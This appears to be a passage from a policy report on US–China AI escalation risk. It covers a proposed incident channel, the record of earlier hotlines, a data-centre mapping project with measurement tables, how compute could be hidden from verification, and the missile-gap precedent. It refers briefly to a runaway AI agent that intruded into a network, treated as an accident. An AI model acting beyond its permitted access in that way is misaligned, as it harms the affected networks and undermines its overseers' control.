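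Triolo also thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information. Protecting it is difficult because the most convincing evidence is often the most revealing. To show an intrusion was an accident, an American company might have to hand over records of what its agents can do and how it trains them. China might have to reveal how it detected the agents and what was on the network. Chan suggests beginning with technical information that gives away no sensitive details, which would build a habit of sharing but might not persuade anyone in a crisis.

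An example with invented numbers shows how much the evidence matters. Suppose that during a Taiwan crisis, Beijing thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that an intrusion is a deliberate American attack. Washington sends a message calling it an accident. It would send the same message in 90 per cent of accidents, but also in 60 per cent of deliberate attacks, to avoid retaliation. The message should lower Beijing's estimate only to 73 per cent. Now suppose the message comes with technical records that Washington could provide in 80 per cent of accidents but could convincingly forge in only 5 per cent of attacks. Beijing's estimate should fall to 20 per cent.

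An early message would also be more believable. A state that has secretly broken into a ministry has little reason to announce it before the victim notices, because the victim would shut the intruders out. So a warning that reached Beijing before it had found the intrusion would be strong evidence of an accident. At Hugging Face, the developer was the last to find out, and a government in the same position could not send an early warning.

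Elmgren and Koh want to keep questions of attribution out of the channel and deal with clearly hostile acts by states elsewhere, which would stop the channel from becoming a place to trade accusations. But in the ministry case, the two governments would disagree about whether the event was an accident, and so about whether it belonged in the channel. Beijing would probably need to accept notices provisionally, while keeping the right to call the event an attack later.

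### The record of earlier hotlines

A well-staffed hotline is still useless if the other side doesn't answer. Elmgren and Koh report that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. The two militaries have a separate line, the Defense Telephone Link, but calls require 48 hours' notice. If Washington had requested a call at the start of a three-day attack like July's, the call could not have taken place until the last day.

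China also left the military line unused when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, and during the dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States in 2023. It never formally suspended the line, but it cancelled several related military dialogues in response to Pelosi's visit, which made the line unusable in practice.

These episodes differ from a runaway agent because in 1999, 2001 and 2022 Beijing saw itself as the injured party, and silence was a way to show anger. Chinese officials may also have been unable to speak until their leaders had agreed on a position. But in the ministry case, Beijing would again see itself as the injured party, so the record suggests that an American call would be most likely to fail when it was most needed. Written notices would help, because Chinese officials could read the technical facts without appearing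 to negotiate. Elmgren and Koh suggest using the State Department's existing centre for exchanging notices about nuclear risks as a model. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted a back channel to Beijing in place before any crisis, but the record shows that having one is not enough.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren are more hopeful about regular meetings than about emergency calls. They propose a standing dialogue modelled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' navies and air forces discuss safety at sea. The two governments would use it to agree on definitions, share routine information, set procedures for notices and review incidents. Godek and Elmgren argue that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. The maritime talks are a mixed precedent, though, because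 China cancelled them, along with other talks, in August 2022, and they resumed only in 2024.

The review after an incident might be the most useful of these functions. If Beijing had seen the full records of one genuine accident, it could compare the next incident with them. It would also learn whether Washington's first account had been honest, which would help it judge whether to believe later messages.

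Godek and Elmgren would include the armed forces in some subgroups and adapt the military lines to AI, but Elmgren and Koh would keep the incident channel itself civilian because military contacts are easier to disrupt. The two proposals could work together. An incident involving a statistics portal needs different experts from one involving a misfiring warship, and if a dispute closed the military line, the civilian one might stay open.

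### The sceptics' case

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the September summit's limited results may be close to the most that US–China relations allow. He argued that cooperation is harder because China is behind but close enough to think it can catch up. He still sees some value in talks that help each government understand the risks. Chan expects no grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI in the foreseeable future.

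A lack of competent institutions could be as much of an obstacle as mistrust. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up, leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process". The mandatory reporting that Triolo wants may also be hard to get in Washington. On the day he endorsed minimum guardrails, Trump said he opposed strong AI regulation and would not allow it, according to BigGo Finance.

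The motives for talking may not last either. Bessent was willing to talk because the United States led, and Chan thinks Trump's confidence in this lead gave him room to approve the dialogue. If a new Chinese model weakened that confidence, Washington might leave the dialogue just as Chinese systems became capable of causing the most serious accidents. Beijing might demand concessions for staying, as Elmgren and Koh say it has for taking part in earlier channels. It could easily do so because the AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, and the fate of the tariff truce is likely to come up when Trump and Xi meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both sides to fear AI accidents about equally.

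A state could also use the incident channel to disguise an attack as an accident. It could quickly send an apologetic notice about a runaway agent and gain a few days while the victim waited for details. Evidence and later reviews would make this harder but not impossible. A victim fooled once would probably ignore all later notices, including true ones.

These objections are good reasons not to rely on the channel, but the case they make against building it is weaker. It would cost little, and neither text would stop a government from keeping its other precautions. Several experts told VOA that even a modest exchange about recent incidents and safety practices would count as progress. The Hugging Face incident would be an obvious first case. Much of the story is already public, so an honest account would reveal few secrets. Chinese officials could also learn what the records of a real accident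 look like before they had to judge one during a crisis.

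## What a mapping project would have to measure

Several American organisations already want the government to track progress towards AGI more closely. CNAS recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and when frontier models reach important levels of performance. SCSP's *AGI Memo* (2025), from a think tank that Eric Schmidt chairs, compares the United States and China on current technology, national ambition and infrastructure. IFP, another Washington think tank, wants AI companies to publish how far they have automated their own research. It also wants at least $84 million a year for CAISI, the government's testing centre.

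These measures would help show how close each country is to AGI. Escalation also depends on what leaders believe about the other side, what their armed forces have deployed, and how quickly someone can explain an accident.

### The measurements

The table lists 15 proposed measurements in five groups. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The last column uses short names for the five pathways: fear (of a decisive advantage), denial, automation, cyber and accident.

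| Variable | Unit | Best available source | Likely error | Update | Pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: general | Index points, months of lag | Epoch AI, CAISI | Several months, and unreleased models are missing | Each major release | Fear, denial |
| Capability: hacking | Steps completed on a simulated network | AISI, CAISI | Tests have no active defenders | Each major release | Cyber, accident |
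| Capability: AI research | Share of research tasks AI does unaided | Company reports | Companies rate themselves | Quarterly | Fear |
| Capability: military science | Years of ordinary progress per year | Controlled studies | Very few measurements exist | Yearly | Fear |
| Inputs: large data centres | Megawatts, H100-equivalents | Satellite images, permits | A factor of two per site, plus missing sites | Quarterly | Fear |
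| Inputs: chip supply | H100-equivalents a year | Company accounts, trade data | A factor of four for Huawei | Quarterly | Denial |
| Inputs: capacity to run models | Tokens a day at a set quality | Estimates from chip counts | Idle chips look like working ones | Quarterly | Denial, cyber |
| Adoption: military AI | Units using a system | Budgets, tenders, exercises | Trials look like full deployment | Twice a year | Automation |
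| Adoption: time to decide | Minutes | Doctrine, exercises | Mostly secret | Yearly | Automation |
| Adoption: emergency use of civilian compute | Days from order to use | Laws, drills | No public test results | Yearly | Fear, cyber |
| Beliefs: the power of AI | Chance that a lead would be decisive | Speeches, budgets, surveys | Leaders bluff, and surveys don't reach them | Monthly, and after any shock | Fear |
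| Beliefs: the rival's aims | Chance of a secret race or attack | Translated texts, interviews | Ambiguous terms, selective translation | Monthly, and after any shock | Fear, denial, accident |
| Restraint: incident channel | Hours from discovery to a message the other side understands | Joint drills | Drills are easier than crises | After each drill | Accident |
| Restraint: software repair | Days to fix half of known flaws | Scans of public systems | Military systems are out of view | Monthly | Cyber |
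| Restraint: trade deals | Days until they lapse | Official texts | Either side can leave early | Monthly | Denial |

Three rows draw on *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that lists the technical questions whose answers would most help governments plan. One of its proposed measures is National Inference Compute, the rate at which a country can produce model output of a given quality. Another is Compute Mobilization Latency, the time between a government's decision to use the country's computing power for a national purpose and that capacity becoming available. The first measure can mislead without the second, because a country with five times as many chips as its rival would gain nothing from the extra ones in a three-week crisis if it needed a month to put them to use.

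The row on military science reflects the paper's main concern about deterrence. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century of ordinary progress by 2040, before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines had begun its first deployment. Navies rely on such submarines being hard to find. Pruet and colleagues concede that there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science and no sound way to project them, so this row would start almost empty.

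The project should also record thresholds, as CNAS asks, because a small difference in ability can have a sudden effect. Pruet and colleagues give the example of military traps, which are moves that look attractive but turn out badly several decisions later. If one side's AI can reliably plan ten decisions ahead and the other's only eight, only the second side would fall into a trap that closes at the ninth, even though an average score would show the two models as nearly equal.

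### How to find a data centre

Computer chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, and a large data centre needs bulky equipment to get rid of it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* begins with news, company announcements and other databases to find candidate sites. Analysts then measure the cooling equipment in satellite images, check it against permits and company statements, and estimate the site's power and computing capacity.

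For example, suppose the cooling equipment suggests that a site's total power is 400 megawatts (MW). According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), a site's total power is typically about 1.3 times what its computers use, which leaves about 308 MW for them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, so the site could run about 237,000 of them.

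Each step adds error. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that this method gives 200 to 500 MW for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, which has a published capacity of 300 MW. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that estimates based on cooling can be wrong by a factor of two. Analysts also have to know which chips a site contains. In Epoch AI's data, Colossus 2 draws 9 per cent less power than Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana but has 36 per cent more computing power.

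Images are still a useful check on what companies say. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where xAI had sought permits for 15. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with the builder's announcements and found that construction was less advanced than claimed.

FAS thinks satellite images are better for following known sites than for finding new ones, and this matters most in China. In late November 2026, Epoch AI's database covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of computing power. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which uses an edition of the database with 86 sites, counts three in China and attributes the low number to the limits of open sources. If China had 15 per cent of the world's large sites, roughly its share of compute in some estimates, the count would have been about 13.

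Other records could fill some of the gap. In *From Gigabytes to Gigatons*, Jin, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compiled an inventory of Chinese data centres by location and linked it to the electricity network to estimate carbon emissions. Their list isn't limited to AI, but it could supply candidates for closer study. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using information from suppliers, because data centres need many specialised parts besides chips.

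A mapping project would need more than a complete list of buildings. A photograph of a roof can't show whether the chips inside are being used to train a new model or answer customers' questions, whether they are idle, or whether a foreign company is renting them.

### How well a state could hide one

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate how detection changes with size. This table summarises their findings.

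| H100-equivalents | What is visible outside | If nobody hides it | If a state hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Very large cooling plant | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but possible |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or chillers too large for an ordinary building of that size | Mostly detectable | May escape detection |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | Hard to detect | Harder still |
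| 100 | Almost nothing, as it fits in a 12-metre container | Practically undetectable | Practically undetectable |

The boundary at 10,000 is uncertain. It comes from one piece of software that found every data centre in its sample above 10 MW and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten say that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers.

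*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed, but that this would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than cost. A mine would be easier to maintain, and an ordinary industrial building would be easier still, because deliveries and staff would attract no attention. The site might not need the public grid, since it could use a reactor like those on some aircraft carriers, which produce more than 130 MW.

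Hiding computing power will also get easier. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that chips perform about 1.6 times as much computation per watt each year as they did the year before. At that rate, the computing power that needs 130 MW today would need only 10 MW in about five and a half years, and 10 MW is near the limit of what the software could find.

Yet a project relying on a hidden site of this size would probably not win a race. The site would have about one-eleventh of the computing power of Colossus 2. In the simple model used earlier for chip controls, that would put the project about a year behind in training models. The site could still run many copies of a hacking model, so hidden sites seem more relevant to a sudden cyber advantage than to a decisive one.

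Chip records also limit how many AI chips a state could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips may have no traceable owner. Epoch AI's records attribute 1.12 million to China. If every untraced chip were also in China, its total would nearly double, which corresponds to about three months of progress in the same model. A government might therefore do better to run a secret project in a known data centre.

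### What leaders believe

The project would need to estimate the views of a few people around Xi and Trump. This is harder than counting a data centre's chillers, because a leader's opinion can change after a single briefing and leaders often have good reasons to conceal what they think. The project would also need to estimate what each group thinks the other believes, because Beijing is more likely to act early if it expects Washington to do so.

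Officials' statements are easy to collect, but they are also easy to make and often target a particular audience. They are most useful when they change, or when an official says one thing to a Party meeting and another to foreigners. Actions may also contradict them. For example, Trump talked of winning the AI race but loosened chip controls.

Budgets are more convincing because a government has to give up something else, but they appear late and often serve several purposes.

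Readers can learn from translated texts how officials and military writers argue among themselves. But translators tend to choose striking documents, and the Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous. A project could reduce both problems by translating everything an office published in a given month and having two translators interpret the ambiguous passages independently.

A mapping project should also trace each claim to its origin. Suppose a hostile article is 1.5 times as likely to appear if Beijing fears an American breakthrough as if it does not. Ten independent articles would multiply the odds that Beijing has this fear by about 58. If all ten repeated one speech by Xi, together they should multiply the odds by only 1.5.

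Researchers can use surveys to ask about beliefs directly. Pruet and colleagues thank 18 interviewees, including former senior defence officials and heads of research organisations, none of whom was confident of predicting AI's effects. One said the problem was a "visceral belief gap", not a lack of information. Such interviews help measure beliefs in Washington but not in Beijing.

A better survey would put the same questions to advisers and academics in both countries, then ask each group to guess the other's answers. If the Americans guessed that 70 per cent of the Chinese group expected AGI to be decisive, but only 30 per cent did, the 40-point gap would measure how badly the Americans had misread them. The leaders themselves wouldn't take part, and Chinese respondents might give only approved answers, but the results would still be better than guessing from slogans.

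### An unannounced Chinese model

Suppose that in spring 2027 CAISI gets access to an unannounced Chinese model that performs as well as the best public American models. Analysts would have to work out Beijing's intentions for themselves, unlike the players in the Two Moonshots exercise that Predd and colleagues describe.

The entry for general capability changes immediately. If the previous estimate was a lag of seven months, the new one might be a range of zero to four months, because the first tests would cover few subjects. The entry for hacking becomes less certain until someone tests the model on a simulated network.

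The entries for inputs now need an explanation. In the chip-control model, a developer closing a seven-month gap through compute alone would need about 4.3 times the compute outsiders thought it had. The million untraced chips could not increase China's total compute by that factor. But one company might have enough if Beijing had transferred other companies' chips to it, which would also mean that China can mobilise compute faster than expected. Better methods, distillation or stolen weights could also be the explanation. Analysts could look for sudden compute shortages at other Chinese companies and check whether the model's answers closely resemble those of an American model.

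Military adoption does not change yet, because no army has had time to install the model. Restraint may weaken, because Bessent was willing to hold talks while the United States was ahead.

Beliefs change the most. Suppose American analysts put the chance of a secret Chinese race to AGI at 37 per cent before the discovery, and such a surprise is three times as likely if the race exists. Their estimate should rise to 64 per cent. If the company publishes the model's weights a month later, and a government racing in secret would be, say, a fifth as likely to allow that, the estimate should then fall to 26 per cent, lower than before the discovery.

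The next table gives invented ranges for the chance that each pathway leads to some escalation within a year. The ranges are for a case in which AISI has also found, by the end of the month, that the model is very good at hacking.

| Pathway | Before | First week | After a month | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a decisive advantage | 1–4% | 2–15% | 1–5% | Suspicion of a secret race rises, then falls |
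| Economic denial | 40–70% | 60–90% | 60–90% | Washington wants tighter controls in either case |
| Faster or automated decisions | 1–4% | 1–4% | 1–4% | No army uses the model yet |
| Sudden cyber advantage | 3–10% | 3–25% | 5–15% | Tests replace guesses about hacking |
| Accident mistaken for an attack | 1–5% | 1–5% | 2–8% | Anyone can now run the model |

In the first week, some ranges widen considerably because analysts find they know less than they thought. Publishing the weights then makes a secret race less plausible but a runaway copy more likely.

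### Why a single score would mislead

Combining these estimates into one score would hide changes in individual risks, though newspapers and ministers would find it easy to use. Averaging the midpoints in the last table gives 14 before the discovery, 21 in the first week and 19 after a month. The average barely changes between the first week and the end of the month, although the estimate for fear of a decisive advantage falls by nearly two-thirds. Economic denial dominates the average because it is common, and it usually leads to a sanction or an embargo.

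If the project gave more weight to pathways that might lead to war, someone would have to decide whether a nuclear exchange counts a thousand or a million times as much as a tariff, and that choice would determine the score. The project also couldn't test its score against past cases, as banks test credit scores against millions of past loans, because no confrontation between nuclear powers has begun with an AI breakthrough. Years without such a confrontation provide little evidence about the risk. If the risk were the same every year, ten such years would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only annual risks above 26 per cent.

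Reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single number, as long as the project explains what makes the range wide. The range of 3 to 59 per cent for the five-link chain in the earlier example is too wide for a headline, but researchers can break it down by link to see what to study next.

Scenarios can show how the links fit together without being predictions. CNAS divides the approach to AGI into four phases: both countries are pursuing it, one is close, one has it, and both have it. A project could write a scenario for each phase and list what outsiders would see if it were beginning. CNAS warns that the phases may blur, so some scenarios should have no clear moment of breakthrough.

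Forecasts work best on questions that events will soon settle, such as whether China will let its suspension of the minerals ban lapse on 27 January 2027, or whether both governments will name the staff of the incident channel by June. Forecasters can then calculate a Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. An 80 per cent forecast scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not. After a few dozen questions, the project would know whose probabilities to trust on trade and diplomacy, but it would have much less reason to trust the same people on nuclear war.

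### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, American officials and politicians feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had shown how powerful Soviet rockets were. That December, an American intelligence estimate projected that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational intercontinental missiles within a few years. By September 1961, American intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at only 10 to 25.

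The early estimates relied heavily on how many missiles Soviet factories could build, because analysts knew little about how many existed. American spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so the lack of missiles in the pictures proved little. Khrushchev made things worse by boasting about missiles he didn't have. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, favoured high estimates.

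President Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, but he couldn't publish the secret photographs. His administration expanded its missile programmes anyway, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on the issue in 1960. Kennedy's officials soon learned that the United States was ahead, yet they continued a large build-up, and by 1967 the country had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said that year that better information about Soviet plans would have made such a large arsenal unnecessary. Domestic politics and rivalry between the armed services also contributed to the build-up.

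A map of AI could repeat these mistakes. A company's founder may boast as Khrushchev did, and three Chinese data centres in a database prove as little as a few clear photographs did in 1959. The project should therefore keep separate columns for what China could build, what it has built and what analysts have confirmed.

Correcting the error also carried risks. In October 1961, Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric publicly described how far ahead the United States was in nuclear weapons, which exposed Khrushchev's bluff. The following year, Khrushchev secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. Historians disagree about how much he wanted to make up for his weakness in long-range missiles and how much he wanted to protect Cuba. But Gilpatric's speech may have helped to cause the Cuban Missile Crisis, the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War.

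### Whether clearer information makes war less likely

Sarah Kreps, writing in Kreps and colleagues, prefers a fast, open race to a slow, secretive one because she sees ambiguity as the main danger. She wants governments to see enough of each other's progress, through published test results, estimates of computing power and information about models, to revise their expectations gradually. Governments could check some of this through energy use and hardware audits, without seeing a company's code. She also hopes that AGI will eventually help leaders predict how a rival would interpret their actions.

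Kreps uses the nuclear crises of 1945 to 1962 to show how uncertainty leads to danger. Her argument fits the missile gap well but the Cuban missile crisis less well, because by then Washington had a much clearer picture of Soviet forces and Moscow knew it.

She recognises that a country may put itself at a disadvantage by being open while its rival is secretive. Miles Brundage instead objects that fast competition leads companies to neglect safety and security. The collection's editors ask whether this pressure would also make openness less likely.

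Pruet and colleagues add that understanding a rival better can encourage a state to attack by making it confident of victory. They also suspect that uncertainty about AI has produced a "false stability", in which governments do nothing because they don't know what to believe. Clearer information could end this calm by showing one side that its chance to act is disappearing.

Fearon's two explanations for war help to separate these effects. Better information helps when rivals disagree about who is stronger. It doesn't make a promise about the future more believable, so it can't remove the motive for preventive war. In the earlier example, a declining state attacked if it thought there was more than a 28 per cent chance that its rival was secretly racing. Suppose a perfect map then told it the truth:

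- If it had suspected a race with 40 per cent probability, it would have attacked without the map. With the map, it attacks only if there really is a race, so the chance of war falls from 100 to 40 per cent.
- If its suspicion had been 20 per cent, it would have stayed peaceful without the map. With the map, it attacks if it finds a race, so the chance of war rises from zero to 20 per cent.

Clearer information therefore helps most when leaders are already frightened. It may do harm when they are calm, unless the prospect of discovery deters the rival from racing. The example leaves out this deterrent effect, which could be large. Kreps's argument is also stronger if information arrives steadily, because leaders would then have time to bargain before a rival's lead became frightening.

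### What to publish

A detailed map could help an attacker. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* notes that disabling cooling systems, transformers or generators can shut down a large computing cluster. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* cites a claim by the consulting firm Gladstone AI that relatively cheap sabotage could disable today's leading sites for months.

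Much of the risk already exists, because Epoch AI publishes annotated images of large American sites and a foreign intelligence service could find the sites on its own. But a list that combined their locations with their weakest parts and the time needed to replace them would save an attacker a lot of work. Nobody in Washington is clearly responsible for deciding what is too dangerous to publish. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) says that because the government hasn't classed the data-centre industry as critical infrastructure, no federal agency is responsible for analysing new risks to it.

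The project could publish national totals, ranges and methods but keep exact layouts and recovery times private. It should be just as careful with its estimates of red lines. If it reported that Beijing would probably tolerate a six-month American lead but not a 12-month one, some officials in Washington might aim for 11 months.

Publication could also make the next edition less accurate. A state that learned how analysts had found a site might disguise its cooling equipment or move work to smaller buildings. Readers might remember only the most alarming number. The project would need to publish in English and Chinese at the same time, explain every large revision, and say which observations would raise or lower its estimates.

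If the whole map were secret and only Washington had it, Beijing could reasonably suspect that it was a list of targets. American and Chinese researchers could instead make separate estimates from the same open data and publish both. Where the estimates differed, each government would at least see what the other side's experts thought it was doing.
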